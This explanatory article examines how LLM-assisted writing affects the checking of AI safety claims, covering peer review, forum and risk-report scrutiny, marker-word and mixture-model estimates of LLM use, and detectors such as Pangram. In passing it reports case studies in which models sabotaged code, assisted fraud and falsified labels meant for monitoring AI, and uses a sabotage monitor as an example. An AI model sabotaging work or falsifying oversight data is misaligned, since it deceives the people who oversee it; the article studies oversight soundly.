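# AI-assisted writing and the scrutiny of AI safety research

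## What is AI-assisted writing, and how are safety claims normally checked?

AI-assisted writing is text written with help from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and able to write, edit, translate and answer questions. That help can range from correcting a verb to writing a full draft. Researchers across the sciences now use LLMs this way, including those who study whether AI systems are safe.

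AI safety research is the study of what harm AI systems could do and how to prevent it. A large part of the field is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and on checking whether they do. Safety claims can affect whether a company releases a model or a government intervenes, so it matters who examines them before other people rely on them. Those examiners usually work from a piece of writing.

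Writers had help long before LLMs. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) list mentors, collaborators, professional editors, translators and journal templates as earlier sources of help. They note that an LLM differs from these because it can produce fluent text at scale and can introduce errors or unsupported claims that are hard to detect.

### One sentence, six kinds of help

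Suppose a researcher has built a monitor, a program that watches an AI model for signs of sabotage. She staged 50 sabotage attempts with one model, and the monitor caught 41. The table shows how six kinds of help could affect the sentence she writes to report this result.

| Kind of help | What the researcher supplies | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | "The monitor catched 41 of 50 sabotage attempt, but we tested only one model." | "The monitor caught 41 of 50 sabotage attempts, but we tested only one model." |
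| Rewording | The same sentence | "In a single-model evaluation, our monitor reliably detected sabotage, with a catch rate of 82%." |
| Translation | "El monitor detectó 41 de los 50 intentos de sabotaje, pero solo lo probamos con un modelo." | "The monitor detected 41 of the 50 sabotage attempts, but we only tested it with a model." |
| Clean-up of dictation | "So it got, what, forty-one of the fifty, the sabotage ones, and that's one model, we haven't tried others yet." | "The monitor caught 41 of 50 sabotage attempts on one model; tests on others will follow." |
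| Drafting from notes | "monitor 41/50, one model" | "The monitor caught 41 of 50 sabotage attempts on one model, which suggests that it could serve as a practical safeguard." |
| A paper by an agent that also ran the experiments | "Find out whether the monitor catches sabotage, and write it up." | "The monitor caught 41 of 50 sabotage attempts, but we tested only one model." |

Correcting the grammar doesn't change the claim, but rewording it in this example adds the word "reliably", which the researcher never used, and drops the number of attempts. Without that number, readers can't tell how precise the 82% figure is. With 41 catches in 50 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the monitor's true catch rate runs from about 69% to about 90%. With 4,100 catches in 5,000 attempts, it would run from about 81% to 83%.

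Spanish *un* can mean "one" or "a". The English translation uses "a", which removes the caveat that only one model was tested, and a researcher who needed the translation may well not notice. In the dictated version, "yet" has become a promise of further tests. In the version from notes, the LLM has added a conclusion about practical safeguards that the researcher may or may not believe. These errors aren't inevitable, and an author who rereads carefully will catch many of them.

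The agent's sentence is unusual because it matches the corrected sentence word for word. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, such as writing code, running it and reading the results. The wording is fine, but it may be that no person has looked at any of the 50 attempts, and a reader can't tell from the sentence whether anyone has.

Two narrower terms distinguish these cases. AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and an LLM then reworded, as in the top two rows. AI-generated text is text whose wording comes mainly from an LLM, whoever had the ideas, as in the bottom two. Translation and dictation fit neither term neatly, since the researcher composed the thought but the LLM chose most of the final words. Feng and colleagues define LLM-assisted writing as the use of tools that transform and reorganise language, which excludes systems that frame the research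 question or design the study, such as the agent. They concede that heavy use of an LLM for ideas or for summarising the literature makes this distinction less clear.

Safety research already includes work at the far end of this range. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had AI agents work on ten alignment failures and has published the agents' proposed fixes.

### What safety researchers produce

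Much AI safety research consists of experiments on models. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic posted four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Evaluations are more standardised tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the quantities it computes on the way to an answer. Conceptual work consists of arguments about how some kind of AI system would behave, often one that nobody has built. AI companies also write risk reports, which explain how dangerous they think their own models are and why.

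How far an outsider can check a safety claim depends a lot on whether it comes from an experiment, a conceptual argument or a risk report. Another team can rerun an experiment if the code and the model are public. For a conceptual argument, the text is all the evidence there is, so a vague word in it is a flaw in the argument itself. A risk report is hard to check because much of the evidence may be held inside the company, where readers can't see it.

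The same work may appear in several places. Many papers go first to arXiv, a public server for preprints, which are papers posted before or without peer review. Some go on to the big AI conferences or to workshops, smaller meetings that are often attached to a conference and usually easier to get into. Conceptual arguments and early results often appear on LessWrong, a public discussion site, or on the Alignment Forum, its more selective sister site for alignment researchers. Companies publish risk reports and plenty of research on their own websites.

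### How peer review works

In peer review, other researchers assess a submitted paper before a venue decides whether to accept it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds one of the largest AI conferences, and its procedure is fairly typical. For the main track of its February 2027 meeting, AAAI (2026) assigns every paper three reviewers. If their reviews are negative enough, AAAI rejects the paper without giving the authors a chance to reply. The remaining papers get additional reviewers, bringing the total to as many as five reviews, and the new reviewers can't see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own. Authors then have a week to answer questions and correct factual mistakes, and the committee discusses the paper before the decision. Reviewers and authors aren't supposed to know each other's identities. The process takes about four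 months.

Reviewers recommend whether to accept a paper, but more senior researchers make the decision. At NeurIPS, another of the largest AI conferences, an area chair handles a batch of papers and their reviews, and a senior area chair oversees the area chairs. The organisers explain in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that they often accepted papers that an area chair defended against the reviewers. They also rejected some high-scoring papers because an area chair had found a serious problem that the reviewers had missed.

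A venue's organisers can turn a paper down without full review, which is called a desk rejection. NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejects papers that reveal their authors' identities, and may desk-reject papers that shrink the margins or exceed nine pages of main text. These rules concern form, so an anonymous, correctly formatted paper with a false central claim still goes to the reviewers.

Reviewers now have a great many papers to check. AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference, from more than 75,000 authors. Roughly 23,000 remained after the organisers removed those that broke the conference's policies, nearly twice the number under review a year earlier. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that 22,977 papers each received at least two human reviews, plus one from an AI system that the conference was trying out.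 *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) puts the number of papers at nearly 26,000, perhaps because it includes the special tracks, and adds that every paper in the second phase had at least three human reviews. NeurIPS has also grown, from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025.

The conferences have recruited many more reviewers, but experienced ones are scarce. AAAI expanded its program committee to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's number and a faster increase than that in submissions. Well over half the members therefore can't have served on it the year before. NeurIPS reports that it had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. It had 1,663 area chairs for 21,575 papers, or about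 13 papers each. The organisers also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. Verma points out that most reviewers are graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, and that almost none are paid.

These figures describe AI research in general, but safety papers go through much the same system. AAAI runs a separate alignment track and asks its reviewers, among other things, whether a paper engages with earlier alignment work and whether its evaluation is good enough to show that the method is useful (AAAI, 2026). Authors get seven pages for their main content. They may attach supplementary material, but reviewers don't have to look at it. A reviewer can therefore follow the track's rules and still judge a safety claim almost entirely from seven pages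 of prose and figures.

### Who checks everything else

A preprint's claims often go unchecked at first. AAAI lets authors post a paper publicly while it is under review, and the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, requires a public preprint. Readers can therefore cite a result for months before a reviewer reports on it, and they can keep citing it even if the reviewers reject the paper.

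The Alignment Journal should fill part of the gap for theoretical work. An action editor, whose role resembles an area chair's, leads each paper's review under a senior editor's supervision. The editors want claims whose significance doesn't depend on a particular model or dataset, including conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They reject a lot of what the field produces without sending it to reviewers: benchmark papers, model evaluations with no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability results that report findings in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. These desk rejections are judgements about substance, whereas NeurIPS checks margins and page counts at that stage. Model evaluations that offer no such advance will have to be scrutinized elsewhere.

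On the forums, readers do most of the checking, after posts are published. The Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the number of members who can post without any review at about 50 to 100. Everyone else either submits a post for approval or publishes on LessWrong and hopes that a member or administrator promotes it. The FAQ describes the forum's "distributed rating of quality" as a form of peer review. A good critic can reply within hours, but nobody assigns one, so some posts may get no expert review. The page of such a post may look much like that of a post that several experts read and found nothing wrong with. LessWrong's moderators also stop some posts by new users from going live. They list these publicly, partly because their own judgement is fallible, as they write in *[New] Rejected Content Section*.

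A company that publishes on its own site doesn't have to show the work to outsiders first. Some companies bring in outside evaluators anyway, especially for risk reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR published the review on March 12, a month after the date of the version it had examined, together with a second review of a revised version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a separate Anthropic risk report, also from February, about AI systems automating research and development. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to non-public information, and the evaluators had more editorial independence than in earlier arrangements of this kind.

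The evaluators can check claims more closely than a conference reviewer can, because they see evidence that the public text leaves out. Their reviews are also voluntary and irregular. When Anthropic issued its next risk report in August 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance, had the authority to request an external review. The blogger Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

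### How wording affects the checking

Reviewers, forum readers and outside evaluators all start from a text, and its wording can affect what they understand, whom they trust and which errors they notice.

Most obviously, reviewers need to understand what the researcher did before they can find the flaw in it, so an LLM that clarifies a badly written paragraph may make the paper easier to criticise. It may also make a caveat easier to miss, as the rewording did with the monitor sentence. The reworded version still includes the words "single-model evaluation", but a reader with a dozen other papers to get through may remember only "reliably detected sabotage".

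Nobody can check everything, so readers take some claims on trust. They look for signs of care and competence, and for a long time good prose was one of them. Readers could underrate a sound experiment described in clumsy English or overrate a weak one described fluently. An LLM can make both read equally well. Readers also often treat a claim as testimony, a statement they may take as the author's own belief and may ask the author to defend. If an LLM wrote the claim that the researcher's monitor could serve as a practical safeguard, she may realize she doesn't believe it when someone asks her to defend it.

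A mistake like "catched" is harmless, but a reader who notices it may slow down and check the nearby numbers more carefully. Polishing the text with an LLM removes that warning. LLMs can also add errors that read smoothly, such as fabricated citations, which refer to works that don't exist or don't match the stated details. But the researcher could use an LLM to look for errors, by giving it her draft and the log of all 50 attempts and asking whether the monitor really caught 41.

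## How common is AI-assisted writing in scientific papers, and how is it measured?

In December 2025, an estimated 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs that an LLM had helped to word them. A few months later, a detector flagged every passage in 28% of the papers submitted to one track of NeurIPS. These figures can both be right because they measure different things, and either is easy to misread without knowing how it was produced.

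Authors' disclosures are little help in measuring LLM use. In a random sample of 200 computer science papers from February 2024, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, found only two that disclosed using an LLM in the writing. Researchers therefore infer LLM use from the text by counting telltale words, comparing papers with text they had an LLM write, or running a detector on each paper.

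### Counting marker words

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some ordinary words soon became much more common in scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues looked for such words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected from its earlier trend, and "underscores" nearly 14 times as often. Style words whose frequency rose sharply after LLMs came into use are called marker words.

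Scientific vocabulary usually changes because the subject matter does. Kobak and colleagues found 190 words whose use grew unusually in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and almost all were content words such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they found 454, of which 379 were style words like "notably" that could appear in a paper on any subject.

If a word like "delves" appears far more often across a million abstracts than its use before 2022 would predict, the excess is hard to explain without LLMs. Researchers can use that excess to calculate the minimum share of papers written with LLM help. A single "delves" doesn't show that a particular abstract was written this way, since people used the word before 2022.

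Let β be the share of abstracts that an LLM helped to word. Let q be the share of all abstracts that contain a given marker word, p_human the share that would contain it if nobody used LLMs, and p_LLM the share of LLM-assisted abstracts that contain it. The whole collection is a mixture of assisted and unassisted abstracts, so

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

and solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human).

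Anyone who has the abstracts can count q. To get p_human, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. They couldn't measure p_LLM, because nobody knows which abstracts had help. But a share can't be greater than 1, and putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible, so the result is a minimum:

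β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human).

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the old trend predicted 33%. The trend implies that 67% of abstracts should have lacked the word, but about a quarter of those now have it, since (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%. Even if LLMs put "these" into every abstract they worked on, they must have worked on at least about a quarter of all abstracts.

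LLMs don't use "these" in every abstract they work on, so the true share is probably higher than the minimum calculated from this one word, and could be much higher. If they used it in 60% of those abstracts, β would be 0.17 / 0.27, or 63%.

Holzwarth and colleagues narrowed that gap by using many words at once. They chose a list from the 379 style words and counted the papers that contained at least one word on it. A longer list makes an LLM-assisted paper more likely to contain one of the words, which pushes p_LLM towards 1, but it also catches more papers that people wrote unaided. If 99 in 100 human-written papers contain a word from the list, LLM use can barely raise the count, and random noise hides the increase.

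They tried 19 cut-offs for which words to include, threw out those that gave a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one that gave the highest minimum. Usually, nearly every paper contained a marker word from that list, which suggests that p_LLM was close to 1. They therefore treat the minimum as an estimate of the true share.

### What the biomedical papers show

Holzwarth and colleagues analyzed 1,194,287 English-language papers from PubMed Central, a US government repository of open-access biomedical research. The papers dated from 2017 to 2025, and all had Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections. They estimate that an LLM helped with the wording of 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. Their estimate for December 2025 alone is 89%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

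A paper counts towards the 89% if an LLM helped with any part of it. Long sections therefore tend to get higher estimates than short ones, since they give the author more chances to ask for help and the LLM more chances to use a marker word. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues also took a random passage of 255 words from each, about the length of an abstract. These are their estimates for December 2025:

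| Part of the paper | Whole text | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper, without abstract | 89% | 40% |

Authors seem to use LLMs about twice as often for a passage of Discussion as for a passage of Methods. That is mildly reassuring, because readers who want to know what the researchers did will look in the Methods. But authors explain what their results mean in the Discussion, and an overstated conclusion there can mislead people as badly as a wrong number. The figures for passages may be somewhat low, because a short description of a lab procedure gives an LLM few chances to use telltale words like "crucial".

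The differences between countries are larger. For 2025 as a whole, the estimates range from 85% in South Korea and 82% in China to 39% in the United States and 28% in the United Kingdom. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest of the world. The British estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the true share could easily be 20% or 40%.

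Many authors surely use LLMs to correct their English, which would explain a good part of this gap. Another part may come from how LLM use is measured. Kobak and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in abstracts, and suggest that native speakers might use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words LLMs produce. Counting words would then miss much of native speakers' LLM use.

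### How far to trust the 89%

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on 100,000 simulated texts representing a period before LLMs and another 100,000 representing a period after, with a known share of LLM-assisted texts in the second batch. The procedure estimated that share to within 2 percentage points, regardless of its size.

In the simulation, though, human vocabulary stayed the same from one period to the next. The test is good evidence for the algebra and the way they chose the word list, but it doesn't show whether a straight line drawn through 2018–2022 correctly predicts how people would have written in 2025 without LLMs.

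The weak point of this approach is that people who read LLM-worded prose every day may start to write that way themselves, so some of the surplus of LLM-typical words may come from people who never asked an LLM for help. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people's speech is already changing in this way.

The result is quite sensitive to how much LLM vocabulary people have picked up in their own writing. For the comparison between countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 marker words. About 95% of all 2025 papers contained at least one of them, and their estimate of 68% implies that they expected about 84% to do so without LLMs. If people had picked up enough of these words to raise that 84% to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%.

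Some authors also bias the estimates the other way by avoiding words like "delve", which have become embarrassing to use. Holzwarth and colleagues say they don't know which effect is stronger, but they think both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. The timing supports this, because the estimates began to climb in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and people rarely change their writing habits that quickly.

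Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues collected about a dozen. In mid-2023, 20% of 3,838 postdocs used LLMs to refine text, and 22% of 2,165 biomedical authors had used them to write or edit manuscripts. In a survey of 816 researchers that ended in April 2024, 43% used them for some kind of direct writing. By the summer of 2025, the publisher Wiley found that over 70% of respondents used them for writing assistance such as copy-editing and translation.

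That is close to the 77% estimated for papers published in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A survey counts people, and a paper with six authors needs only one who uses an LLM to count as AI-assisted. But a paper published in 2025 may have been written in 2024, when fewer people used LLMs. Some respondents may also not admit to using them.

Survey figures also depend on which uses of AI the question covers. Wiley's press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, gives a higher figure because it covers AI use for any purpose. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, cites an early-2024 survey in which only 9% of researchers used LLMs "frequently" or "very frequently" for direct writing tasks. In a survey of 5,229 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues list, 28% had used AI to edit a paper but only 8% to write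 a first draft.

### Comparing papers with LLM-written text

Liang and colleagues estimated the unknown p_LLM by having an LLM produce scientific text and counting the words in it, rather than replacing p_LLM with 1.

They began with paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT. An LLM boiled each paragraph down to an outline and then wrote a new paragraph from the outline, so that they had a human version and an LLM version of roughly the same content. For every word in the vocabulary, they worked out how often it appeared in the human sentences and how often in the LLM ones. They then took a new batch of papers and looked for the mixture of the two that fitted it best. Formally, they chose the share α that maximises the sum, over all sentences x, of

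log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

where P(x) is the probability of finding that sentence's combination of words in human text and Q(x) the probability of finding it in LLM text. This is known as a mixture model.

With a single word, it reduces to the equation for β above. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of LLM sentences, and 2% of the sentences in a new batch of papers. Then α is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. The full model does this for thousands of words at once.

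Liang and colleagues applied this method to 1,121,912 papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and 15 journals of the Nature group. They estimated that by September 2024 an LLM had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts and 19.6% of those in introductions. The estimates were lower for mathematics abstracts (7.7%) and the Nature journals (8.9%). Within computer science, the share was a few percentage points higher among authors who post many preprints and in crowded research areas.

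In a test that should have been easy for the model, Liang and colleagues mixed human sentences from 2022 with known amounts of LLM text, from none up to 25%, and the estimates were never off by more than 3.5 percentage points. The model gave 2.4% for computer science abstracts from November 2022, when almost nobody can have used ChatGPT, so about two points of any later estimate are probably error. When they had an LLM proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one point. The method therefore barely detects grammar correction, which makes it useful for measuring heavier rewording but misleading as a measure of all AI assistance.

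The method's main weakness is that its estimate depends on which LLM and prompt the researchers choose. In the example, 5% of LLM sentences contained "pivotal". If a different prompt had produced it in 3%, the estimate for the same papers would have been (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 50%. As a real example, Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that used mixture models on computer science abstracts on arXiv from early 2024. Their estimates were 18% and 35%.

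Writing a paragraph from an outline is also only one way scientists use LLMs. Asking an LLM to smooth a finished paragraph will produce different words than asking it to write from an outline, and nobody knows what share of authors use each method.

### Why earlier estimates were so much lower

The first widely reported figures were far below 89%. Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts had been processed with an LLM, and Liang and colleagues' estimate of 22.5% was at the high end. Gray searched the full texts of papers from all fields and concluded that LLMs had probably been used in more than 10% of those published in 2024. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) tracked 12 words, such as "delve" and "intricate", across six databases. *The diffusion of large language models in published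 academic articles* (Siler, 2026) measured the density of 228 marker words in 7.3 million papers from four publishers.

These are the estimates for 2024, some of them as Holzwarth and colleagues list them:

| Study | Texts | What the figure counts | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full papers, all fields | Surplus of papers with marker words | 12% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Surplus of abstracts with marker words | 13.5% |
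| Kousha and Thelwall | Full papers from several databases | Surplus of papers with marker words | 16% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September | Share of sentences | 22.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Share of abstracts with any LLM help | 31% |
| Siler | Full papers, four publishers | Share of papers with unusually dense marker words | 36% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | Share of papers with any LLM help | 52% |

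The lowest three figures are surpluses, q − p_human, without the division by 1 − p_human. For the word "these", the surplus is 17%, and the division would raise it to 25%. Kobak and colleagues called their figure a lower bound, since an LLM-processed abstract with none of the marker words adds nothing to it. Many people who quoted the number left out the "at least". Gray's 12% uses a stricter test, because a paper had to contain two marker words to count.

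Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 31% for abstracts from the same year, more than twice Kobak and colleagues' figure, though Holzwarth's collection of papers is smaller and includes only open-access work. Their figure for whole papers that year is 52%, and it rose to 89% over the following year.

The estimate from Liang and colleagues is also lower because it counts sentences. If LLMs modified 22.5% of sentences, a fifth of authors might have let an LLM rewrite everything, or nearly all of them might have had it redo a sentence or two. Siler's method is closer to that of Holzwarth and colleagues, and his figure rose to 57% for 2025. They argue that this is still too low because he assumes that human and LLM writing never have the same density of marker words, when in practice the two often do.

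### Running a detector on each paper

All the methods above measure AI-assisted writing across a large collection of papers, but they can't determine whether a particular paper used AI. A conference that wants to enforce a rule on AI use has to judge each submission, so it needs a detector.

Pangram is a commercial detector that several venues use. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track explain that it splits a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. Pangram flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the detector score is the percentage of windows it flags. A 6,000-word paper might have 20 windows, and if Pangram flags 15 of them, the score is 75%.

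A flagged window can still contain a lot of human writing, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that an LLM wrote 75% of the paper. The chairs stress that even a score of 100% means only that there is substantial AI use in many parts of the text, not that all of it is AI-generated. An LLM could also have touched up a sentence in each of the five windows that Pangram didn't flag.

The score also depends on the size of the windows. When the chairs reran the detector on the 2026 submissions with windows of about 100 words, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Smaller windows locate AI use more precisely, but they give the detector less text to judge. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, and all ten scored 100% with the default windows. Their average score fell to 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows.

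Pangram very rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran it on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. They tested version 3.3.2, the one NeurIPS used. Pangram has since replaced that version, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before the spread of AI text.

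Pangram keeps false alarms this rare by letting more AI-written text through. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 LLM versions rewrite abstracts from an outline, much as Liang and colleagues had done, so that an LLM chose all the words. They then ran 400 rewrites from each version through Pangram. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. A count of AI-assisted papers based on a detector is therefore likely to be too low, and how low depends on which models the authors used. The test did not include Anthropic's Claude models.

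Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and found that these can fail on new models whose vocabulary has changed. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions they could test this way. It caught 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Such changes can also make counts of marker words less reliable. Kobak and colleagues drew up their list from 2024 abstracts, and if later LLMs stop using those words, the counts will drop even if authors use LLMs as much as ever.

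How detectors treat light editing is less settled. The NeurIPS chairs took ten 100-word passages from papers written before ChatGPT and had an LLM work on them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages in which the LLM made only changes that the track's rules permit, such as copy-edits. When the LLM completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the LLM wrote 20% or less.

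*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a 2026 study, reports contrary evidence. After an LLM made what the study classes as light edits, Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of abstracts from 2023–2025. It had flagged none of the 2013–2015 abstracts before editing. The study used a threshold of 0.50, which is looser than 0.75, and other researchers might class some of its light edits as rewrites. Still, ten passages are too few to safely conclude that an author who only asked for polishing can't get a high score.

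### Machine learning papers

Liang and colleagues estimated that AI use was higher in computer science than in the other fields they studied, and more recent evidence suggests that it has kept growing there. The best comparison for AI safety comes from the NeurIPS chairs and concerns the conference's position paper track. Position papers argue for a view rather than report experiments, so they resemble the conceptual arguments common in AI safety. The track's 2026 rules allowed AI in the main text only for copy-editing and similar minor changes.

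The chairs ran Pangram on the submissions. For comparison, they also ran it on papers from the track's previous year, samples from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, and papers accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The 2022 FAccT papers predate ChatGPT, so any high score among them would be a false alarm.

| Venue and year | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more | Papers |
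|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| NeurIPS evaluations and datasets, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |

None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 2%, but that is far too low to explain 70.5%. Most of the high scores must reflect real use of LLMs, and the chairs were confident enough to desk-reject 178 papers.

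The rise within a single year is steep in both NeurIPS tracks. Part of it may come from the detector. GPT-5 came out between the two submission deadlines, and Pangram detected its rewrites most reliably, so authors who switched to it would have become easier to detect even if they used LLMs no more than before. That effect is unlikely to account for a jump from 5.6% to 43.7%.

Position papers score much higher than papers about datasets, perhaps because they consist almost entirely of argument. That would fit the biomedical papers, where the Discussion had far more LLM help than the Methods. The gap between NeurIPS and FAccT is harder to interpret because the NeurIPS figures are for submissions, whereas the FAccT papers had all passed peer review, and reviewers may have rejected some heavily AI-worded papers. Pangram classed only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026, another big machine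 learning conference, as AI-generated.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, cover far more papers with their own detector. They scored 5.7 million sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers and flagged any section that scored higher than 99% of comparable sections from 2016 to 2022. Without LLMs, one would expect the detector to flag about 1% of sections. It flagged 4.1% in 2023 and 25.4% in the first seven months of 2026. In some AI-related fields the scores levelled off or fell in 2026, and Li and colleagues suspect that newer LLMs write in a style their detector recognises less well.

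### Why 89% and 28% don't conflict

Suppose a biologist writes a 5,000-word paper herself and has an LLM smooth out two paragraphs of the Discussion. The 89% is meant to include her paper. Pangram would split it into about 17 windows and might flag one or two of them, for a score of around 10%, or it might flag none. Her paper would be among the 28% only if every window contained enough LLM text for Pangram to flag it.

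Both sets of researchers also published figures that vary widely with how AI use is measured. An LLM had helped with 89% of whole biomedical papers but only 40% of random 255-word passages from them. The share of NeurIPS position papers with heavy AI use is 28% if the threshold is a score of 100%, 43% if it is 90%, and 71% if it is 50%.

The gap appears even within biomedicine, so the difference in field isn't the main reason for it. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran the detector Pangram on full papers from 13 major biomedical journals and found at least one flagged passage in 12.4% of those published in 2025. For the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of biomedical papers had some LLM help. Some of the difference may come from the choice of journals, since Kobak and colleagues found fewer marker words in the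 most prestigious ones. But a detector that very rarely flags human writing will also miss a lot of edited text, which seems to make up most AI-assisted writing.

The detector built by Li and colleagues also predicts what the LLM was asked to do. It classified most of the flagged arXiv sections as polished or paraphrased and fewer than 2% as written from scratch, a category that excludes drafts expanded from an author's notes. Individual predictions may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches the surveys, in which far more researchers had used AI to edit a paper than to write a first draft.

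## How common is it in AI safety research?

The share of AI safety papers worded with an LLM's help is unknown. The most detailed evidence comes from a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which is only one part of the field. Its program chairs ran the AI-text detector Pangram on every paper and peer review from the workshop's three editions, and published the results in 2026.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal workings of neural networks, the kind of system behind LLMs. Safety researchers hope it will let them find out what a model is doing when its answers alone don't show it. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, two of the chairs of the 2026 *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote in their proposal for it that the current lack of understanding causes significant problems for safety. Some people in the field care more about the science than about safety, but the field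 overlaps heavily with safety research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the field's unsolved questions, has authors from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety organisations such as Apollo Research, and several universities.

### Who is submitting

The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, and the last two editions were only seven months apart. Two more doublings would bring submissions to about 3,200, roughly the size of the whole ICLR conference in 2022. The chairs think much of the growth reflects a young field attracting more people. They also suspect that AI tools play a significant part, but they don't estimate how much.

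Single-author papers also rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190), which accounts for roughly a quarter of the workshop's growth. Papers with several authors still increased more than fourfold, so lone researchers with an LLM can't explain all of the growth. Single-author papers also increased 13-fold in one year at TMLR, a machine learning journal, so the trend isn't limited to interpretability.

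More people also submit several papers at once. In 2024, about 6% of submissions came from someone who was first author of more than one paper at that edition. By 2026 the figure was 19%, and one person was first author of six.

Coding agents have made this much easier. The chairs point out that anyone can now give an agent a research question, tell it to run the experiments, and get back a document that looks roughly like a conference paper. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors both had higher detector scores than the rest, which fits that explanation. But a researcher who works alone has no co-author to fix her English, so she may have used an LLM only for the wording.

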